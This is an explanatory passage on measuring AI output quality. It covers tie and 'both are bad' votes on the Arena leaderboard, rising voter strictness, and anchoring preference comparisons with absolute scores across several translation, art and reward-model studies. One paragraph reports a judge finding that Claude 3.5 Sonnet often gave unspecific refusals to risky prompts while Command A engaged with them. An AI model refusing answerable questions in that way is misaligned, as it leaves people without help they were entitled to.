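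This makes sense if a draw often means that the question gave neither model a chance to outdo the other. Two models of very different ability can both name the capital of Australia. A visitor who presses "tie" is probably right that the answers are equal, but the vote doesn't show that the models are equally capable.

Tang and colleagues count "tie" and "both are bad" votes as the same outcome, a draw. In the votes that Chen and colleagues analysed, 18.7% were "tie" and 17.0% were "both are bad", so nearly half of the draws were rejections of both answers. Harder questions should produce fewer pairs of good answers and more pairs of bad ones. These changes could offset each other when the labels are combined, which might explain why the draw rate hardly changed between moderately easy and very hard prompts.

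The data from Chen and colleagues fit this explanation. On easy English prompts with no follow-up, visitors rejected both answers 14.7% of the time, compared with 17.2% for English prompts in general. The extra draws that Tang and colleagues found on the easiest prompts are therefore probably ties between acceptable answers. However, the two studies used different votes and definitions of "easy", and in one of them a single model rated the difficulty.

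Tang and colleagues also found that draws had little to do with how close the models' ratings were. The risk ratio stayed near 1 except in the tenth of comparisons with the widest rating gaps, where it was between 0.89 and 0.96. They take this as evidence that draws don't indicate equal ability.

That test is weaker than it looks, because formulas that treat ties as a sign of closeness may also predict only a small drop in ties as the rating gap grows. With settings that make equal competitors tie half the time, Davidson's formula predicts ties in 49% of comparisons at a 100-point gap and 46% at a 200-point gap. Rao and Kupper's formula predicts 47% and 39%. If most models on the site were within 100 points of each other, the tie rate would barely change with the gap, even if ties tracked closeness perfectly. The higher tie rate on easy and objective questions is better evidence against treating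 ties as a sign that models are equal.

### The same models, judged more harshly

Users often complain that an AI assistant has become worse. The model may have changed, or users may have come to expect more. Chen and colleagues separated these explanations by studying only models that stayed the same. Some were dated versions that their developers had promised not to change, such as gpt-4-0314, and others had published weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models, cast between May 2023 and August 2024.

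The statistical method compares votes on a pair only with earlier or later votes on the same pair. A weak pair has a high rate of "both are bad" from the start, so its arrival on the site can't create a trend. The table shows the average monthly change, in percentage points.

| Vote | Average share | Monthly change, whole period | Monthly change, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are bad | 17.1% | +1.71 | +1.91 |
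| One answer is better | 63.9% | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| Tie | 19.0% | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Stronger model wins, among votes with a winner | 66.7% | +0.13 | 0.00 |

Visitors increasingly rejected both answers, while their preferences between the two models hardly changed in 2024. Fourteen pairs of models received at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all fourteen pairs, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. On average, the later votes came 5.3 months after the earlier ones.

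Preferences were less stable in 2023. The stronger model's share of wins fell by as much as 9.4 points in the first months and then settled. Chen and colleagues note that those months had few votes and few models, so the evidence for stable preferences comes mainly from December 2023 onwards.

The researchers tested several other explanations for the rise. One was that visitors had begun to ask harder questions, which would make unchanged models look worse. After the researchers allowed for the prompt's language, length, difficulty and number of turns, the rise was still 1.57 points a month. On easy English prompts it was 1.30. The rise also appeared in each of the seven most common languages. It appeared among models whose answers had stayed the same length, too, which makes a hidden change in those models' settings less likely. In the periods between changes to the voting page, it ranged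 from 1.03 to 2.61 points a month.

Another explanation is that the site gradually attracted stricter people. To test this, the researchers followed individual voters, identified in the log by a code based on their network address. Among people who voted over at least a month, the rise in "both are bad" votes was 1.90 points a month. When the same voter judged the same pair again at least a month later, the rise was 2.30 points a month, though there were far fewer of these votes. Newcomers were also stricter, as their first vote on a given pair was 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad" for each month later that they started voting.

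This is good evidence that voters became stricter, but the most plausible alternative explanation is that their prompts became harder. A returning voter may learn to ask questions that models get wrong, and the log contains no text, so the researchers couldn't compare votes on identical answers. For common prompts that recur on the site, the estimated rise was 1.61 points a month, but the margin of error included zero.

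The voters may also have noticed more mistakes without raising their standards. A person who learns to check a model's references will reject more answers even if their minimum standard stays the same. Chen and colleagues count both changes as becoming "pickier" because they can't tell them apart from the votes.

One plausible cause is that people got used to better models. Seeing a strong model in one comparison didn't make a voter harsher in the next, so if better models do raise people's standards, they probably do so over many encounters, including some outside the site.

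### How far "both are bad" is an absolute signal

Chen and colleagues describe voters as choosing "both are bad" when the better answer falls below their threshold. That makes the vote an absolute judgement, but its meaning changes if the threshold moves. They estimate that the same pair of models attracted 17.8 points more rejections in August 2024 than in May 2023.

This trend can't be projected far ahead, because at 1.71 points a month an average pair would pass 100% in about four years. The data end in August 2024, so they don't show whether the rise slowed, stopped or reversed with later models.

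The rise in rejections may also partly reflect a change in how people used the buttons. Almost all the extra rejections replaced votes for a winner rather than ties. Some voters may have still preferred one poor answer to the other, but rejected both because they had started using the buttons to judge whether answers were acceptable. Their threshold for calling an answer bad could have stayed the same. Chen and colleagues recommend asking voters for a forced choice and a separate judgement of acceptability, which would show whether this explanation is right.

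A "both are bad" vote also applies to a pair of responses, so it is hard to turn into a score for one model. Suppose a model gives unacceptable answers to 40% of prompts, and its failures are independent of its opponent's. Both models fail on 4% of prompts if the opponent fails on 10%, and on 20% if the opponent fails on half. The same model therefore has a "both are bad" rate five times as high against the weaker opponent.

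Chen and colleagues corrected for the moving threshold in data on 18 unchanged models. For each model, they measured how the rejection rate changed from month to month in pairs that didn't include it, then subtracted this shared change from the model's own figures. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models seemed to be getting worse, by 1.40 points a month on average across all 18. Afterwards, the average was 0.19 points a month.

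The unchanged models act as an *anchor*, something of known quality that ties judgements from different times to the same scale. They correct the trend, but what counts as acceptable still depends on the voters in the period chosen as the starting point. Fixed pairs of prompts and answers would be a stricter anchor, because voters would judge exactly the same text each time.

A moving threshold can also affect the ranking if both kinds of draw count as half a win. Suppose 64% of votes on a pair have a winner and the stronger model gets two-thirds of them, which is close to the averages in the study. The stronger model's lead is then about 75 points. If a 14-percentage-point rise in rejections reduces the share of votes with a winner to 50%, the lead shrinks to about 58 points, even though neither model has changed and voters who choose a winner still prefer the stronger one equally often.

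### What a place on the leaderboard leaves out

Arena describes its leaderboards as ranking models by how often people prefer them. The model in first place therefore tends to win, but the margin may be very small. A model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, but its position can still be uncertain. Arena therefore reports a range of possible ranks next to each model's place. If one model's score could be anywhere from 1,490 to 1,510 and another's from 1,485 to 1,500, and all the others are well below, each of the two could be first or second. Arena calls such models tied, which is unrelated to the "tie" button that voters can choose.

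The ranking doesn't show whether the best model's answers are acceptable. The scores don't either, because their zero point is set by convention. In its 2025 analysis, LMArena set the zero point by fixing the score of Mixtral-8x7B, an older open model, at 1,114.

A rank also doesn't show whether models in general have improved, because some model is always first. Scores can show this if comparisons still connect the new models to old, unchanged ones. On the scale used by Chen and colleagues, which fixes one version of GPT-4 at 1,000, the average score of models in the site's comparisons rose from 823 in May 2023 to 1,067 in August 2024. A typical model from the later month would be expected to score 78% against one from the earlier month, with a draw counting as half a win.

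The models improved a great deal between May 2023 and August 2024, but the raw rate of "both are bad" votes barely changed, going from 19.4% to 20.6%. From the scores alone, one would expect far fewer rejected answers. A plausible explanation is that better answers and stricter voters roughly cancelled out.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that companies with proprietary models tended to score higher, and that scores appeared to rise with the number of models a company released.

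In July 2026, Arena began ranking models by the factual accuracy of their responses as well as by preference, according to its *Product Changelog*. Later that month it added rankings from reward models based on millions of visitors' preferences. Reward models can extend the ranking without waiting for new votes, but if they learn only from which response won, their scores, like the votes, have no zero point.

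## Projects that collected comparisons and scores on the same material

A leaderboard built from votes can't show whether its best model gives acceptable answers, but a project that also collects scores may be able to. Machine translation researchers have used both formats for years. WMT, the field's annual conference, runs a large evaluation in which people judge many systems on the same texts. Annotators used to rank several translations side by side. Around 2016 and 2017, WMT moved to direct scoring, in which annotators see one translation at a time and give it a number.

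*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) describes two drawbacks of ranking that direct scores avoid. Showing every system's output at once is difficult when annotators judge whole documents. If annotators see only some of the systems together, a system that happens to be shown with strong ones is at a disadvantage, and researchers need a statistical model to correct for this. Scores only need to be averaged, and the average also gives some indication of quality. But scores given in isolation are noisy, so translation researchers have since looked for ways to bring back comparison while keeping the scores.

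### Marking errors in one translation or two

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators judge the same translations in three ways. In separate marking, they saw one translation at a time and marked each error with its type and severity, and a formula converted these marks into a score. In side-by-side marking, they did the same with two translations in view. In plain comparison, they chose "much better", "better" or "about the same" without marking errors. The same three people judged each translation in all three formats, so differences between annotators can't explain the results.

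The researchers turned the error scores into choices and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Language pair | Separate marking | Side-by-side marking | Plain comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| English to German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |

Plain comparison hardly improved on separate marking. The only large gain came when annotators saw both German translations while marking errors. Agreement was low throughout, partly because Song and colleagues deliberately paired systems of similar quality. They suggest that plain comparison is harder than it looks because annotators must weigh accuracy against style in their heads.

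Side-by-side marking helped most when two translations contained the same mistake. An annotator who sees them separately may mark it in one and miss it in the other. For Chinese to English, annotators marked such shared errors consistently 27% of the time when they saw the translations separately and 67% when they saw them together. For English to German, the figures were 45% and 79%. Consistency also rose between translations that never appeared together, from 27% to 47% for Chinese to English and from 46% to 64% for English to German. Perhaps comparing had made the annotators more alert.

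In side-by-side marking, a translation with no marked errors scores 0 regardless of the translation shown beside it. In plain comparison, a 0 means only that nobody preferred the other translation, and both could be full of errors. Song and colleagues estimate that plain comparison costs about a third less than separate marking. That saving is worthwhile for someone who wants only a ranking.

### Several translations on one screen

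Zouhar and colleagues extended this approach to more than two translations. Professional translators saw up to four Japanese versions of an English text, marked the errors in each version and scored it from 0 to 100. Under the written definitions, a translation scoring 85 or more needs little or no proofreading, one at 45 to 60 is usable only after substantial revision, and one at 20 or below needs complete retranslation.

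Nine machine systems and one human translator supplied the translations. The table's last column averages the ten published scores for each format.

| Translations on screen | Time per passage | Average difference between two annotators | Average difference when one annotator repeats | Errors marked per passage | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 s | 20.0 | 9.7 | 1.9 | 72.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 s | 19.0 | 14.1 | 1.3 | 79.7 |
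| 3 | 53.7 s | 17.0 | 10.5 | 1.5 | 76.9 |
| 4 | 59.3 s | 19.0 | 8.4 | 1.6 | 76.8 |

Annotators took 31% less time per passage with three translations on screen than with one, and their scores were closer to each other's. Zouhar and colleagues recommend this format. Its advantage in consistency is less clear, because annotators who judged the same translation twice agreed with their own earlier judgments slightly less often than when they saw one translation at a time.

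Annotators also marked fewer errors when they saw several translations at once. With two on screen, they spent about as long per marked error as with one (42 seconds, compared with 41), so some of the time saved may have come from checking less thoroughly. With three on screen, the time per marked error fell to 35 seconds, so they also seem to have worked more efficiently.

The same ten sets of translations scored four to seven points higher on average when shown with others than when shown alone. With a pass mark of 75, the average system would fail when shown alone and pass when shown with others. The order of the systems changed less, although the human translator rose from fifth place to third when three or four translations were on screen. Scores from different layouts therefore shouldn't go into one average, even when the written definitions are identical.

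Zouhar and colleagues found a very small but consistent tendency to score a translation lower when a stronger one was on the same screen. Mixing the groups at random should prevent this from favouring any system, but an individual score still depends a little on the other translations shown with it.

### Fifteen experts and 150 paintings

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, collected comparisons and scores from the same people and then combined them. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting judged 150 works, 50 each of flowers and birds, landscapes, and figures. Each category had its own panel of five, who all judged every painting in it on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality.

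The experts first scored every painting from 1 to 5 on each quality. Beforehand, they looked at reference paintings that illustrated the five levels, and could return to them at any time. After a two-day break, they compared pairs of the same paintings and chose A, B or a tie for each quality. They compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in each category. In total, they gave 3,750 scores and made 45,900 comparisons.

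To measure agreement, Zhao and colleagues ranked the 50 paintings twice for each expert and quality, once from the scores and once from the comparisons. Kendall's W measures how similar several rankings are, where 1 means they are identical. It averaged 0.795 for the comparisons and 0.697 for the scores, and was higher for the comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality.

This isn't quite a like-for-like test, because each painting appeared in about 24 of an expert's comparisons but received only one score per quality, and 50 paintings sharing five possible scores must include many ties. Zhao and colleagues therefore also converted the scores into choices on the same 612 pairs. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of pairs when they compared directly and on 28.7% when their scores were converted. Fleiss' kappa was 0.373 for direct comparisons and 0.306 for converted scores,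 so direct comparison still produced more agreement when the methods were matched pair by pair.

The order of the tasks may explain part of it. The experts always made the comparisons after they had studied and scored every painting. Zhao and colleagues collected the scores first so that the comparisons couldn't influence them, and they acknowledge that some familiarity may have carried over. If half the experts had started with comparisons, the study would have shown how much the order mattered.

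The experts used the scale very differently, despite the reference paintings. Their mean scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and one gave a 1 or a 5 in 10% of ratings while another did so in 81%. The means may differ partly because the three panels saw different paintings. But each category contained a similar mix of good, medium and poor works, so much of the difference probably reflects how strict the experts were. The comparisons didn't entirely remove personal habits, since the experts' shares of ties ranged from none to 25.7%.

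Experts agreed more when comparing, but comparing took about 108 hours of their time in total, while scoring took about 7. Zhao and colleagues point out that one expert's comparisons give a stable ranking, with a correlation of 0.860 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons. Three experts' scores correlate at 0.910 with the ranking from all five experts' scores. At the average speeds, those three experts would need about an hour and a half in total, while the one who compares would need more than seven hours. When expert time is limited and a rough ranking is enough, adding scorers looks like the better choice.

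### Turning a ranking into scores

The comparisons give an order within each category but have no zero point, so they can't show whether the best landscape is excellent or merely the least bad. Zhao and colleagues took that information from the scores. They assumed that experts who disagree about most scores may still agree about a few, and that those few can set the scale for the rest.

For each category and quality, they looked for two paintings at each of the levels 2, 3 and 4 on which the five experts' scores differed least. They left out levels 1 and 5 to avoid problems at the ends of the scale. The chosen paintings became the anchors, with three to six per group because some levels had too few paintings that the experts agreed on.

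A program then went through the comparisons and adjusted each painting's strength after every win, loss or tie, as in chess ratings. After each full pass, it moved the anchors part of the way back towards the strengths that matched their scores:

new strength = old strength + 0.15 × (target − old strength)

If an anchor with a target of 1,500 had drifted up to 1,600, this step would lower it to 1,585. On the next pass, the program would use that corrected strength to rate the paintings compared with the anchor. The program repeated this 150 times, so the comparisons determined most of the order while the anchors kept the strengths near the experts' scale.

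A final formula converts a strength q into a score between 1 and 5:

score = 1 + 4 / (1 + exp(−(aq + b)))

The researchers chose a and b to fit the anchors. The number a sets how many points a gap in strength is worth, and b sets which strength counts as a 3. If a is 1, b affects three items with strengths of 2, 1 and 0 as follows.

| Strength from comparisons | Score if b = 0 | Score if b = −3 |
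|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.2 |

Both columns fit the comparisons equally well. Only the anchors can show whether the three items are good or bad.

As a check, Zhao and colleagues repeated the procedure with Davidson's version of the Bradley–Terry model, which has its own formula for ties. With anchors, the two methods' scores differed by 0.16 points on average, and their distributions were statistically compatible in all 15 groups. Without the pull towards the anchors, the average difference grew to 0.28 points, and the distributions were compatible in only 8 groups. The two rankings still had a correlation of 0.999, so leaving out the anchors affected the level and spacing of the scores but barely changed their order.

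The close match with anchors is weaker evidence than it seems, because both methods were pulled towards the same targets. It shows that the choice of formula hardly matters, but it doesn't show that a painting with a calculated score of 4 deserves a 4. A better test would be to withhold some of the scores the experts agreed on, calculate scores for those paintings from the comparisons and the remaining anchors, and check how close they came to the experts' scores.

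In the same study, training a model on comparisons alone made it better at ordering the paintings but left its scores far too high. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that reads images and text, originally gave the paintings an average score of 4.48, while the combined expert scores averaged 2.95. After training on its own majority votes between pairs, its correlation with the experts' order rose from 0.504 to 0.628, but its average score fell only to 4.27.

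Zhao and colleagues corrected this without human scores by first spreading the model's comparisons over the 1-to-5 scale. The correlation rose to 0.709 and the average score fell to 2.84. But their formula always gives the weakest painting in the training set about 1.2 and the strongest about 4.8. That worked here because the test paintings were chosen to include good, medium and poor ones. A collection of uniformly bad paintings would have received the same range of scores, so this step can't replace human anchors.

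Paintings also differ from model responses in ways that favour comparison. An expert can take in two paintings quickly and doesn't have to check them for factual errors. Anchoring should still work for responses, provided that comparisons connect the anchors to all the other responses. In ordinary preference data, annotators compare only answers to the same prompt, so every prompt would need at least one anchor.

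### Scoring each response before choosing

Some language model developers collect scores and preferences in one sitting. Cohere's technical report *Command A* (2025) describes how annotators compared the model of that name with competitors on about 800 prompts. For each prompt, they scored each of the two responses from 1 (flawed) to 5 (perfect) and could label common faults. They then chose one of five options, from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better".

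This order makes annotators consider whether each response is good before they choose between them. An annotator could give two wrong answers about the boiling point of water a 1 each and still record that one is slightly better, or give two good answers a 5 each and still record a preference for the one with an explanation.

Cohere's headline results are win rates, which count a tie as half a win and leave out the scores. Command A's win rate against GPT-4o on general prompts was 50.4%, which would be the same whether both models usually earned a 5 or a 2. Grouping "slightly better" with "much better" didn't change the ranking of the models, but Cohere found that annotators were more confident in their choices when they had both options.

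When Cohere collected training data, annotators scored two responses to each prompt, and the company made a preference pair whenever the scores differed. If the higher-scoring response fell short of the top score, the annotator also rewrote it. Cohere could use the rewritten response as an example for the model to imitate or as the preferred response in a new pair.

Rewriting the better response is a practical remedy when that response is still bad, because the model isn't trained to treat it as the best available. But as Cohere describes the rule, annotators rewrote a response only when the scores weren't tied. A lenient annotator who gave "100 °C" a 3 and "Water cannot boil at that height" a 1 would correct the first answer. A strict annotator who gave both a 1 would not be asked for a correction, and the pair would be dropped from the preference data. Asking for a rewrite whenever neither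 response reached a minimum score would cover these pairs too.

Cohere did use some ties to train its reward model. In the last stage of training, it gave tied pairs from the most trusted data a target of 0.5, meaning that each response should be equally likely to win.

Cohere's safety tests show how far absolute and relative results can diverge when judges answer a different question for each. Judge models rated 80.0% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses to risky prompts as safe, compared with 70.4% of Command A's, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet won only 26.4% of direct comparisons on the same prompts. When two responses were equally safe, the judges chose the higher-quality one, and Cohere explains that Claude often gave unspecific refusals while Command A engaged with the question. "Relative safety" therefore partly measured helpfulness, and a developer who saw only the win rate could have wrongly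 concluded that Command A was safer.

### Reward models trained on both kinds of judgement

If scores and preferences contain different information, a reward model should benefit from both. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) tested this with scores and graded preferences for the same responses. One kind of reward model learned to predict people's helpfulness scores, while the other learned from preferences using the Bradley–Terry formula.

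| Training | Result on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Preferences, ordinary Bradley–Terry | 91.5 |
| Preferences, with strong preferences weighted more heavily | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness scores | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness scores, then weighted preferences | 93.7 |

The best model trained on scores and the best one trained on preferences were about equally good. Recording how strong each preference was seems to have helped more than the choice between the two formats. The model trained on both did best, which *HelpSteer2-Preference* attributes to the two kinds of data complementing each other, but its lead was only 0.7 points and it also had an extra round of training.

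RewardBench checks whether a reward model ranks a better response above a worse one, so it can't show the main benefit of scores. A model could rank every pair correctly and still give a high reward to two bad responses. Predicting scores teaches the reward model how good a response is, as well as which response is better, but nothing in the later training on preferences keeps its rewards matched to those scores. A developer who wanted to set a pass mark on the final rewards would have to check them against new human scores.

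### When a score contradicts a comparison

When people both score and compare responses, the response with the higher score sometimes loses the comparison. In *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026), nine models each made a video for each of 500 test cases. The cases came from 100 tasks, such as moving a dot through a maze to a key and then to a door of the same colour. People compared the videos in pairs and separately scored each one from 1 to 5 for task completion, correct reasoning and visual quality. If the scores clearly favoured one video and the comparison favoured the other, the researchers changed the comparison to match the scores.

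The rule is reasonable when a task has a right answer. If one dot reaches the door and the other doesn't, a vote for the second is probably a mistake, or was cast for its better picture. But the scores averaged all three qualities, including the picture, so appearance could affect them too. When quality is a matter of judgement, the two formats can give different results because people weigh things differently when comparing side by side, in which case the change removes a real preference.

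The researchers also used the changed labels to validate the project's automatic scoring program. They compared each model's share of wins among people with its share according to the program and found a correlation above 0.9. The program scores each video against fixed rules, so moving the human preferences towards people's own scores could have inflated the correlation. Reporting the number of changes and the correlation with the original comparisons would show whether it did. Having someone review each contradictory pair would also be safer than letting either format automatically overrule the other.

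### Training on two bad answers

If a developer discards a pair labelled "neither" or treats it as a tie, the model doesn't learn to avoid either answer.

Another option is to label each of the two answers separately as undesirable. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a training method from 2024, can learn from such labels. Each example is a prompt and a single response, labelled desirable or undesirable. The method measures how much more likely the response has become than it was under the starting model, and compares this change with a reference point, which is roughly how far the model has drifted on average. Training pushes desirable responses above the reference point and undesirable ones below it.

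If the four labels record which responses are acceptable, they convert directly into a rating for each response. "Both" gives two desirable responses, "neither" gives two undesirable ones, and "A" or "B" gives one of each. Labels that record only a preference can't be converted this way, because the preferred response may still be bad. For example, converting a preference for "100 °C" over "Water cannot boil at that height" would mark "100 °C" as desirable even though it is wrong.

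Marking both answers as undesirable discards any preference between them and gives the model no better answer to learn from. If "100 °C" becomes less likely, the probability has to go to other answers, including "110 °C". The training data therefore needs a good answer as well, such as Cohere's rewrites or the expert answers that Sencar and colleagues used. A corrected answer can also turn a "neither" pair into two clear preferences, because it is better than both originals.

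### Cost, information and the order of questions

The projects suggest several ways to collect absolute information alongside comparisons.

| Design | Cost | Information kept | How one judgement can affect another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison (Song and colleagues) | About a third less than marking errors separately | Order and rough size of the difference | No second question |
| Scores for several outputs on one screen (Zouhar and colleagues) | Up to 31% less time per passage than one at a time | Level and order, except where scores tie | Scores depend on what else is on screen |
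| Two scores, then a preference (Cohere) | Two extra answers per pair, but no extra reading | Level, order and preferences between equal scores | The preference may simply follow the scores |
| Scores in one session, comparisons in another (Zhao and colleagues) | About 7 hours for scores and 108 for comparisons | Level and a detailed order | Familiarity may carry over |

Cohere's design is the best value for money when there are two responses to one prompt, because the annotator has to read both anyway and reading takes up much of the time. However, someone who has just given A a 4 and B a 3 will probably feel obliged to prefer A. The preference then adds little, and its agreement with the scores is poor evidence that either is right. The preference is most informative when the scores tie.

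Asking for the preference first could instead influence the scores, so it is still better to score first if the main goal is to learn whether responses are acceptable. A developer can measure the effect by reversing the order for a random tenth of the pairs. If the scores or preferences change noticeably, using separate annotators for the two tasks would be safer.

Separate sessions make sense when many items need a detailed ranking on a meaningful scale, but they needn't take as long as they did in the painting study. Scoring every painting took relatively little time and showed the researchers which paintings the experts agreed on, so most of the time saved would have to come from the comparisons. In a trial that used a model's judgements in place of the experts', the ranking had largely settled well before 612 pairs. With 100 pairs per category, enough to compare each painting with four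 others, the comparisons would take about 18 hours at the same speed instead of 108. The order would be less precise, but the anchors could still show where the paintings fall on the scale.
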